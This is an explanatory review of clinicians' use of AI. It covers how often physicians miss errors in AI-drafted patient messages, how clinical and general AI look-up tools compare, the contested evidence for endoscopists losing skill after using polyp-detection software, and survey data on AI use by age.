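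Several people could still catch the mistake. A pharmacist might see that nobody has ever prescribed him warfarin, and a nurse preparing him for surgery would probably ask when he last took it. But he could have a stroke first and arrive at hospital unable to speak. Doctors can often give a clot-dissolving drug without waiting for a clotting test. If they believe he takes warfarin, they have to delay treatment until they get the result, because combining the two drugs could cause bleeding in the brain.

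### Drafted replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts an answer to a patient's message, and a clinician can send it, edit it or start again.

To test how well doctors check AI-drafted replies, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies. Four of the replies contained errors. One misspelled a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

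PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in an average of 66.6% of four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 physicians (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without edits. At least four physicians per faulty draft must therefore have edited the text but left the error in, so an edit does not show that a physician caught the error.

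Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Every physician worked from drafts, so the results can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without one. Some may not have known the current vaccine guidance. Lack of knowledge is a much less plausible explanation for why only five physicians flagged the problem with the sick child, whose symptoms were textbook signs of ketoacidosis.

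In daily work, clinicians do not use most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed computer logs for 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that pilots elsewhere also had low use and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

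Much of this apparent under-reliance may be sensible. The New York software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Better instructions to the software raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests that some staff had been rejecting drafts because the drafts were poor. The logs can't show how many good drafts staff rejected or how many bad ones they sent.

### Look-up tools

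Clinicians also put questions directly to AI tools such as OpenEvidence, an LLM tool for clinicians that answers with citations to medical sources. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that US physicians send it more than a million questions a day. About two-thirds of US doctors reportedly use it, but this estimate comes from internal data. It appears in IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), which repeats it from a Guardian article.

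Specialised clinical tools are not always more accurate than general chatbots. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared two clinical tools with three general models. They used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 500 items from HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores.

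| Tool | Exam questions correct | HealthBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Some exam results were close, with only three questions separating Claude from OpenEvidence, but the gap was much wider on HealthBench. Twelve clinicians also rated answers to 100 real questions from physicians, without knowing which tool had written each answer. They preferred the general models and rated the clinical tools about the same as the AI summaries in Google Search.

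Feng and colleagues found the opposite when 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, again without being told which AI wrote each answer. The physicians rated OpenEvidence above Gemini 3.1 Pro and newer versions of GPT and Claude on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of verification and completeness. On accuracy, the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 24.7 percentage points.

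Feng and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions may explain the conflicting results, because the *Nature Medicine* team took theirs from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. This can't be the whole explanation, since OpenEvidence also won on the HealthBench questions in their study, though by a smaller margin. The grading probably matters too, because the *Nature Medicine* reviewers scored each answer separately against set criteria, whereas specialists in the later study chose between two answers in their own field.

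OpenEvidence also ran the later survey and paid the respondents, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. However, the researchers had no affiliation with the company, and the company's tool also won among physicians who did not use it. The two studies do not settle the ranking, and neither measured how often a doctor would act on a wrong answer.

An AI answer that cites sources can still be wrong. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), experts examined answers from two older LLMs that first searched a medical library. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant to the question. GPT-4o's answers were fully factual 68% of the time without the search and 62% with it. Better searching and filtering improved results for most models, but not for the two strongest. Clinicians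 who want to verify an answer therefore have to read the cited passage, but the CORA experiment showed that a passage that seems to support a wrong answer can make it more convincing.

### What clinicians say about checking

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of 355 US doctors and nurses said they verify what AI tells them, mainly by consulting trusted databases or opening the cited sources. This is a vendor survey, and Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, one of the databases it names as a means of checking. The figure also doesn't show how often people check, so the 77% could include someone who verifies one answer in ten.

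The logs from UC Davis and New York don't show whether anyone consulted a source, because they recorded only edits and use of drafts. In the message simulation, most of the physicians trusted the drafts and missed most of the errors, which gives reason to doubt that clinicians check AI output. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer without an outside source.

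Clinicians' impressions of their work with AI can differ considerably from computer logs. In the Hawaii pilot, 25 of 79 clinicians said beforehand that they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and only six said so afterwards. But in the logs of the most frequent users, after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. The two groups were not identical, but Harvey and colleagues accept that the clinicians may have misjudged the time they saved.

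Companies that run look-up tools could count how often users open a citation. This count would miss clinicians who check the answer in a separate database, so researchers would also need to watch some clinicians at work.

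## Do clinicians lose skills when they work with AI?

After doctors in Poland began using AI for some colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths less often in the ones they did without it. They may have searched less carefully, or the mix of patients may have changed, so the result does not show that they lost a skill. Studies in Norway and Japan found no similar decline. Colonoscopy appears to be the only field in which researchers have measured clinicians' unaided performance before and after months of AI use.

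During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. CADe software marks possible polyps, which are growths on the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with a higher ADR tend to prevent more cancers, but the rate also depends on the patients, since some have no adenomas.

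### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced CADe software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

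The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The ADR fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced (adjusted odds ratio 0.69), allowing for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists.

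The ADR fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

| Centre | ADR without AI, before | ADR without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

The decline also differed between female and male doctors. The five women's ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the later procedures but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. Budzyń and colleagues do not explain this difference and warn that most doctors did too few procedures for their individual results to be reliable.

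Doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies both before and after AI was introduced. Advanced adenomas are larger or more abnormal than others and more likely to become cancer. Doctors found cancer in six patients before AI and eight after. Any adenomas they missed were therefore probably mostly small.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison centre that continued without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the ADR. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas than those the doctors saw earlier.

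Busier doctors may also have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. In the critique *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) notes that withdrawal time alone could have had a large effect on the ADR. She also points out that it is unclear from the study whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random.

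The researchers adjusted for some differences between the earlier and later patients, including sex and age. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the ADR. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. But the researchers could not fully adjust for changes in why patients came for a colonoscopy, because they did not know the reason for 37% of them.

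Another reason for doubt is that the ADR with AI was only 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the ADR by 8.1 percentage points. With the same gain and similar patients, the Polish ADR with AI should have been about 36%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the software may have done little at these centres. The doctors may also have searched less carefully even when the AI was on.

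Budzyń and colleagues instead take the same figures to suggest that some trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because the doctors in them also used AI and may have become worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors doing the unaided procedures in each trial had used AI.

Regression to the mean could explain why some centres fell further than others. A centre that does unusually well in one period, partly by luck, will tend to do less well in the next. Centre 3 started highest and fell most, which fits this pattern. However, luck should raise some centres while lowering others, so it does not easily explain why all four fell.

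In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues call the work "hypothesis-generating" and say the field needs rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Norwegian doctors after they stopped using AI

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori, a researcher at the University of Oslo, worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

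The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Doctors judged a polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument, such as the forceps used to take samples. Norway's national endoscopy register uses this measure instead of the ADR because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that a polyp is an adenoma. The measure also includes serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. The Polish study left out most of these lesions.

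Pedersen and colleagues classed doctors with more than 1,000 colonoscopies behind them as experienced. The others had done between 100 and 1,000.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it than before they started. The less experienced doctors were 41 on average and the experienced ones 51, so the trial gives no sign that the older group lost more skill.

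The final average overstates how much of their gain the less experienced doctors kept. By that average, they kept more than half. But three of the seven doctors, who had all found fewer polyps than average at the start, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the doctors with higher rates counted for more. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group would have found polyps in about 170 of its 476 final colonoscopies, and it actually found them in 173.

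These doctors also gained experience during the trial. Their final colonoscopies came on average 17 months after those in the first phase. Ordinary practice could have improved their detection enough to hide some harm caused by AI.

The experienced doctors are more comparable to the Polish ones. Their odds ratio after they stopped using AI was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with either a fall of about five percentage points or a small rise. This interval overlaps with the one from the Polish study (0.53 to 0.89), so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

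The trial counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could also have missed a decline in finding very small adenomas. The experienced doctors had not measurably benefited from the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI would have had little reason to change how they searched.

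### Three years of mixed use in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period of use. One Japanese centre installed CADe software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers then matched patients examined with AI to patients with similar characteristics examined without it, which left 4,712 patients, half in each group.

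The researchers divided the doctors into high detectors, who had an ADR of at least 25% before the software was introduced, and low detectors, who had an ADR below 25%. For each group, they kept a running total of how far its results departed from an expected rate. When plotted, this total would gradually bend up or down if performance had changed lastingly, even if no single month looked unusual.

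Both high and low detectors improved with AI. Without it, high detectors continued to improve and low detectors showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports 53 endoscopists and describes their detection without AI as "at least maintained".

This is the strongest evidence against a steady loss of skill, because the doctors used AI for years while the researchers kept measuring their unaided work. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists may get better or worse over three years for other reasons, and that a general improvement could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

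The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) notes that the Japanese study covered one centre, left out beginners and had developers of the software on its team. The editorial also contrasts the study's findings with a Polish decline "especially among less experienced endoscopists", which is a mistake because every doctor in the Polish study was experienced.

Henry and East (2026) raise a different concern in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the Japanese study. Doctors working without AI had found more of the most dangerous growths. High-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, made up 4.6% of the total without AI and 3.0% with it. For invasive cancer, the figures were 1.8% and 0.7%. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a doctor's ADR could hold steady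 while the doctor got worse at finding the growths that matter most to patients.

The counts in the researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) make part of this gap look much smaller. In groups of 2,356 patients each, doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, or 3.4 and 3.1 per 100 patients. The published percentages appear to be shares of all growths found. If so, they would fall whenever AI helped doctors find more small growths, even if nobody missed a dangerous one.

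Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and this difference does not disappear in the same way. Okumura and colleagues argue that doctors should have seen these cancers with or without software, because the tumours averaged about 20 mm across. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the pairing had not captured. This is plausible, but it would mean that the patients were less well matched than they seemed.

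The reply cites the Polish study, a study of trainees and work by Takasu and colleagues as recent research on AI and deskilling in colonoscopy. Okumura and colleagues think these studies differ too much in length, doctors and methods to support a firm conclusion.

### Lost skill or lower vigilance

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may differ because the researchers tested the doctors at different stages. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Working with AI on some days might make doctors less careful on the days without it, and the effect might fade after they stop using AI altogether.

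This would be a fall in vigilance rather than a loss of skill. A doctor who has lost the skill cannot recognise a flat, pale adenoma even when looking straight at it, and would need practice to regain that ability. A less vigilant doctor could still recognise the adenoma but misses it by moving the camera too quickly or not looking behind a fold, and might return to normal within days.

Several details of the Polish study fit lower vigilance better than lost skill. The doctors had 27 years of experience, and the later period lasted only about three months. They also kept practising without AI, since nearly half of the colonoscopies in that period (648 of 1,382) took place without it. They seem unlikely to have forgotten the skill under those conditions. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it,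 which describes effort more than ability.

Experiments also show that AI can change how people search. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when they had AI. In another experiment they cite, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. These results show an immediate effect of having or expecting help, but not that the effect persists when doctors know the software is off.

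Doctors may also have moved their attention elsewhere. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts software to spot polyps may spend less effort watching each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this shift is harmless unless the doctor can no longer manage when the AI is off or wrong. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with their account, but nobody measured what the doctors focused on.

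The Japanese results count against the idea that switching between AI and unaided work lowers vigilance. Those doctors also used AI on only some patients, for three years, yet their unaided detection did not fall. Perhaps vigilance drops in the first few months and then recovers as doctors learn what the software misses. The Japanese centre also assigned AI by room and the Polish centres by day, which might affect how doctors adjust. Both explanations are guesses, and a simpler possibility is that detection fell at the Polish centres because their patients changed.

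The Norwegian trial cannot answer this question either, because its doctors did not work without AI during the middle phase. If their vigilance had dropped and then recovered, the researchers would have missed it.

Even a temporary loss of skill would matter to patients, because many hospitals have AI in only some rooms and software breaks down. A 60-year-old who has a colonoscopy when AI is unavailable could go home with an adenoma that the same doctor would have found a year earlier, before working with AI.

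### An experiment that could separate them

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which every doctor works with and without AI, in random order. That design would account for changes in patients over time, but a doctor who lost a skill while using AI would carry the loss into the period without it. A better trial would also include doctors who work without AI throughout.

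Such a trial would randomly assign endoscopists to use AI on most days or not at all. Both groups would do some colonoscopies without AI every month. The AI group would then stop using AI, and researchers would continue to measure that group's results for several more months. The doctors would also search recorded colonoscopies for known adenomas, taking as long as they needed, to test whether they could still recognise an adenoma when trying hard. The explanations predict different results.

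| Explanation | Unaided ADR while doctors use AI on other days | Unaided ADR after they give it up | Careful search of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Falls in the AI group | Recovers slowly, with practice | Gets worse |
| Lower vigilance | Falls in the AI group | Recovers quickly | Stays the same |
| Change in patients or workload | Falls in both groups | Changes equally in both groups | Stays the same |

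Researchers should also record withdrawal time, which would show whether doctors were hurrying, and count serrated lesions. In their reply, Budzyń and his colleagues agree that a loss of skill might be larger for these lesions, because they take more mental effort to detect.

### Evidence outside colonoscopy

No comparable study seems to exist for radiologists, pathologists, family doctors or nurses, or for clinicians of any kind who use LLMs or ambient scribes. For his review, Sánchez searched up to August 2026 for research on clinicians' unaided performance after using AI. The Polish study is the only one of this kind among his main sources, and he rates it as a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on a single study or a weak design. He did not aim to be exhaustive, and his main sources do not include the Norwegian and Japanese studies.

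The heart-sound experiment tested answers given without AI and found no significant decline, but it covered only 40 recordings. The mammography experiments measured what readers did while they had AI, so they show over-reliance but not whether readers' own skills had declined.

Evidence that automation can erode skills comes from other occupations. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* news article, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Budzyń and his colleagues cite a study of airline pilots whose manual flying had suffered from heavy use of automation.

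The accountants' experience makes lasting deskilling in medicine plausible, but the system had done their work for years, whereas the Polish endoscopists still held the camera, examined the screen and worked without AI on many days. A closer medical parallel would be a doctor who has to write a note alone after letting a scribe write every one for ten years.

Researchers in other fields have nevertheless used the Polish result. Van Zyl calls it a landmark study and uses it to warn psychologists that AI could weaken their diagnostic skills. He describes the result as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy, but the study measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, not accuracy. That share fell by six percentage points. He also suggests that AI may deprive experts of the practice they need, although the doctors in the Polish study were still getting plenty of practice.

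Press coverage in 2026 often relies on the Polish study alone. Lenharo's article, published on 18 June, uses it as the only evidence of skill loss among doctors. The article doesn't mention the Norwegian trial, published two weeks earlier, or the Japanese study, published nine months earlier. *Scientific American* reprinted it in July with a subheading stating that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians". But in the article, Mori, who had worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said that more research was needed to confirm the effect.

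## Do younger clinicians use AI more than older ones?

Younger doctors use AI more than older ones in the United States and the United Kingdom, but the US gap is small until doctors reach their sixties. In a Chinese survey, doctors aged 36 to 45 used it most. Use has grown so quickly that one year's growth is larger than many of the differences between age groups.

### Use by age in the United States

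The most detailed US figures come from *State of AI in Medicine 2026*, a survey of 3,151 physicians in 15 specialties by Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors. eMarketer's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age* gives the survey's figures for the two oldest age groups.

| Age | Share using AI in their practice |
|---|---|
| 30 and under | 61% |
| 30s and 40s | 57% |
| 50s | 55% |
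| 60s | 46% |
| 70 and over | 29% |

AI use differs by only six percentage points between the youngest doctors and those in their fifties. It is nine points lower among doctors in their sixties, and another 17 points lower among those aged 70 or older.

These figures combine two survey periods. Doximity found that 47% of doctors used AI in March and April 2025, and 63% did between November 2025 and January 2026. Every age group in the table is below 63%, so the figures cannot come from the second period alone. eMarketer sets them beside the 63% and describes a "widening generation gap", but showing that a gap has widened would require separate figures for each period. Combining the periods would also exaggerate the age gap if a larger share of the older doctors answered in the first one. Overall use rose by 16 points between the periods, more than the 11-point gap between doctors in their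 thirties and forties and those in their sixties.

Doximity has a commercial interest in these results because its business includes AI search and documentation tools for doctors. Doximity (2026) promotes the company's own assistant, DoxGPT, by reporting a survey in which doctors chose DoxGPT's answer as the best in 61% of comparisons. Doximity cautions that its respondents may not represent all physicians. Older doctors who answer an online survey may be unusually comfortable with technology, in which case the true gap is wider. The 15 specialties leave out radiology, emergency medicine and most kinds of surgery.

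The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The headline figure of 81% counts "any awareness or use" of AI, combining the 72% who named at least one use in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered.

In its press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the AMA says that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", more than double the 38% in 2023. But the 2023 questionnaire had no option for being unsure, so the 38% should be compared with 72%, which is slightly less than double. Even that comparison is imperfect because the AMA has since added uses to its list.

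Physicians' use of AI has continued to grow. In August 2026, a Doximity report found that more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly (Hughes, 2026, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*). By November, more than half used it daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). The earlier survey with the age figures found that only 37% used it daily, so the gaps in the table may already have changed.

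### The United Kingdom and China

The age gap is wider among British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,004 GPs about AI that generates text, including LLM chatbots and ambient scribes. Among GPs aged 35 or under, 67% used it in their clinical work, compared with 36% of those aged 56 or over. The published totals imply about 54% for those aged 36 to 55.

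Overall, 52% of the GPs used generative AI, up from 25% in the 2025 survey. The oldest GPs in 2026 were therefore more likely to use it than GPs of all ages were in 2025.

In a late-2025 survey of 961 physicians in four regions of China, generative AI use did not decline steadily with age (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Use, Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Risk, and Physician Burnout and Fulfillment*).

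| Age | Use it mostly or occasionally | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or under | 58% | 25% | 18% |
| 36 to 45 | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| 46 or over | 58% | 20% | 22% |

Pressure to publish may explain part of this pattern. Among doctors under high pressure to produce research, 11% never used generative AI, compared with 20% of the others. Mid-career doctors may feel that pressure most, although Guo and colleagues did not report pressure by age. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents worked in one province, and the researchers chose hospitals partly for ease of access, so the results may not hold for China as a whole.

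Even where AI users are younger on average, age doesn't predict well whether a doctor uses AI. In *Triadic relations in healthcare*, another survey of physicians, users of generative AI averaged 45.5 years old and non-users 49.9. Given the spread of ages in the survey, a randomly chosen user would be younger than a randomly chosen non-user only about 60% of the time.

### Types of use and unapproved tools

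Doctors who use AI to draft letters face different risks from those who ask it for a diagnosis. In the AMA survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to document visits or billing and 17% to assist with diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of 270 million queries to OpenEvidence, the look-up tool. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their specialty, where they may be less able to spot a wrong answer.

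British GPs who used generative AI used it for different tasks depending on their job. Locums, who fill in temporarily at different practices, were more likely than partners, who own and run a practice, to use it for possible diagnoses (47% compared with 21%) and treatment options (36% compared with 21%). Partners were more likely to use it for letters and for notes during consultations. Locums may not have access to a practice's AI scribe, but they can open a chatbot anywhere. Blease and colleagues reported only statistically significant differences, and they reported none between age groups in the tasks GPs used AI for. However, only 61 of the users were 56 or over, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

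Clinicians of all ages also use tools that their employers have not approved. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at an Atlanta hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool for clinical work (*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*). Two-thirds of the 54 respondents used one anyway, mostly OpenEvidence. Among those aged 35 or under, 80% did, compared with 59% of older staff. The researchers had expected younger staff to use AI more, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few respondents, the true gap could be anything from zero to more than 40 percentage points.

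Among UK GPs who used generative AI, 67% used ChatGPT. Blease and colleagues think many doctors adopted consumer tools before their employers endorsed them. In the US, only 8% of physicians told Doximity that their institution's process for making decisions about AI was clear and that they understood its policies.

There is less evidence on nurses. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 44% of nurses and 52% of doctors use generative AI daily, while 18% of nurses and 9% of doctors never do. These figures compare professions rather than age groups. In Atlanta, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used AI at the same rate as doctors, but the sample included only nine of them.

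Most of these surveys cover tools that clinicians can choose whether to use. But when a hospital installs sepsis alerts or CADe, all the staff who work with them are exposed to AI, whatever their age. The veteran endoscopists in the Polish study, for example, worked with AI because their centres had introduced it.

### Why one survey cannot separate age, cohort and career stage

Everyone in a single survey answers in the same year, so a person's age determines their birth year. No statistical adjustment can therefore separate the effect of age from a cohort effect, meaning the effect of when people were born.

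Years of experience are only slightly easier to separate from age, because most doctors qualify in their twenties. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, a survey of how physicians respond to patients who have consulted AI, shows the difficulty. The doctors under 30 and those with less than five years' experience were the same 76 people. When the researchers entered age, experience and job title into one model, the variance inflation factor was 9.0 for age and 10.4 for experience. This factor measures how much overlap between variables adds to the uncertainty of an estimate:

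VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one variable that the others predict. A factor of 10.4 means that the other variables predicted about 90% of the variation in experience, and that the margin of error is about three times as wide as it would be with no overlap. The researchers dropped experience and reported differences by age, which still include any effect of experience.

Clinicians who entered the profession late can help separate the effects of age and experience. In Atlanta, at least 16 of the 36 clinicians with six years or less in practice were over 35. AI use differed by 21 points between the age groups but by only eight points between the less and more experienced clinicians. Age may therefore have mattered more, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

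Repeated surveys can show whether a generation's habits are fixed. AI use among British GPs doubled between 2025 and 2026, far faster than new doctors could have replaced retiring ones. Unless the two samples differed greatly, many GPs must have started using AI in mid-career or later. But Blease and colleagues could not match individual GPs' answers between years, so they cannot show which GPs changed their habits.

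Differences between employers also complicate the comparison. In the British survey, AI use rose from 32% in the smallest practices to 58% in the largest. As a hypothetical example, if age made no difference but 80% of young GPs worked in the largest practices and 80% of older GPs in the smallest, about 53% of the young GPs would use AI, compared with 37% of the older ones. The real split is probably less extreme. Even if all the young GPs worked in the largest practices and all the older ones in the smallest, practice size would produce a gap of only 26 points. The actual gap was 31 points, so practice size is unlikely to explain all of it.

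AI use also varies with specialty and workload. In China, 20% of doctors in diagnostic fields such as radiology said they mostly used generative AI, compared with 7% in procedural fields such as surgery. US surgeons are older than average, at around 60 according to eMarketer, so an apparent effect of age may partly reflect specialty. Night shifts could have the opposite effect, reducing use among young doctors if junior doctors work more nights. A quarter of Chinese doctors who worked at least three nights a week never used AI, compared with 13% of those who worked one or two.

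Gender may hide part of the age gap. Men were more likely than women to report using AI in both the Doximity survey (57% compared with 49%) and the British survey (56% compared with 49%), and women make up a larger share of younger doctors than of older ones. Blease and colleagues received only grouped data, so they could not adjust for any of these overlaps.

### The reluctant older doctor

Older doctors in the US and UK use AI less, but most are not opposed to it. In the Doximity survey, 11% of doctors aged 60 or over said they had no interest in AI, compared with 5% of all respondents. Between 29% and 46% of the older doctors already used it, so roughly half were interested but had not started.

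British GPs' opinions contradict the stereotype more directly. In *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK*, 71% of GPs aged 56 or over agreed that generative AI would improve diagnostic accuracy, compared with 58% of those aged 35 or under. The correlation with age was weak (0.08, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so this is better evidence against a large age difference than for greater enthusiasm among older GPs. *Awareness and perceptions of artificial intelligence among pulmonologists and thoracic surgeons*, a national survey of 302 lung specialists and chest surgeons, found no significant difference by age in how doctors rated their own knowledge of AI.

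In the 2026 survey, 22% of GPs aged 56 or over expected AI to make general practice less meaningful, compared with 12% of those aged 35 or under. A doctor who expects this can still think that AI will improve diagnosis.

Of the 18 clinicians in Atlanta who did not use AI, 14 preferred other resources, such as the medical research database PubMed, and seven worried about accuracy. Accuracy and reliability was also the most common worry in every age group that Doximity surveyed, including the youngest doctors.

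eMarketer recommends that younger doctors show older colleagues how they use AI and that hesitant doctors begin with low-risk uses such as searching the literature. This might help someone who is interested but unsure how to start. It would do less for a GP in a small practice that cannot afford a scribe.

### Worry about losing skills

Doctors in the AMA survey worried more about AI eroding other people's skills than their own. 70% were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) losing skills, compared with 40% for colleagues and 28% for themselves. The AMA's higher figure of 88% includes doctors who were only mildly concerned.

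Among doctors with less than ten years in practice, 35% were personally worried, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. Early-career doctors may feel that their skills are less secure, and they have more years ahead in which to lose them. Among specialties, primary care physicians worried most, at 34%, compared with 24% of surgeons. LLMs can already do parts of a family doctor's work, such as summarising evidence and suggesting diagnoses, but they cannot perform surgery.

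These answers reflect doctors' fears, and doctors may be wrong about who is at risk. For example, the Polish study that raised concern about deskilling involved only highly experienced endoscopists.

In a survey of British GPs, 16% expected AI to replace some core skills in the next ten years, 34% thought it would change which skills matter, and 41% expected little change. They most often expected AI to affect documentation, but nearly half of those who answered a follow-up question also chose diagnostic problem-solving.

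### Heavier use and missed benefits

People who use AI more will encounter more of its errors, so a group can be better at checking its answers and still make more errors through over-reliance. Suppose a younger doctor asks an AI tool 40 questions a week, an older colleague asks five, and 5% of the answers are wrong. The younger doctor sees two wrong answers a week, and the older one sees one every four weeks. If the younger doctor accepts a quarter of the wrong answers and the older doctor accepts half, the younger one still accepts about 26 a year and the older one six or seven. These numbers are invented, and whether experience makes clinicians harder to mislead is a separate question.

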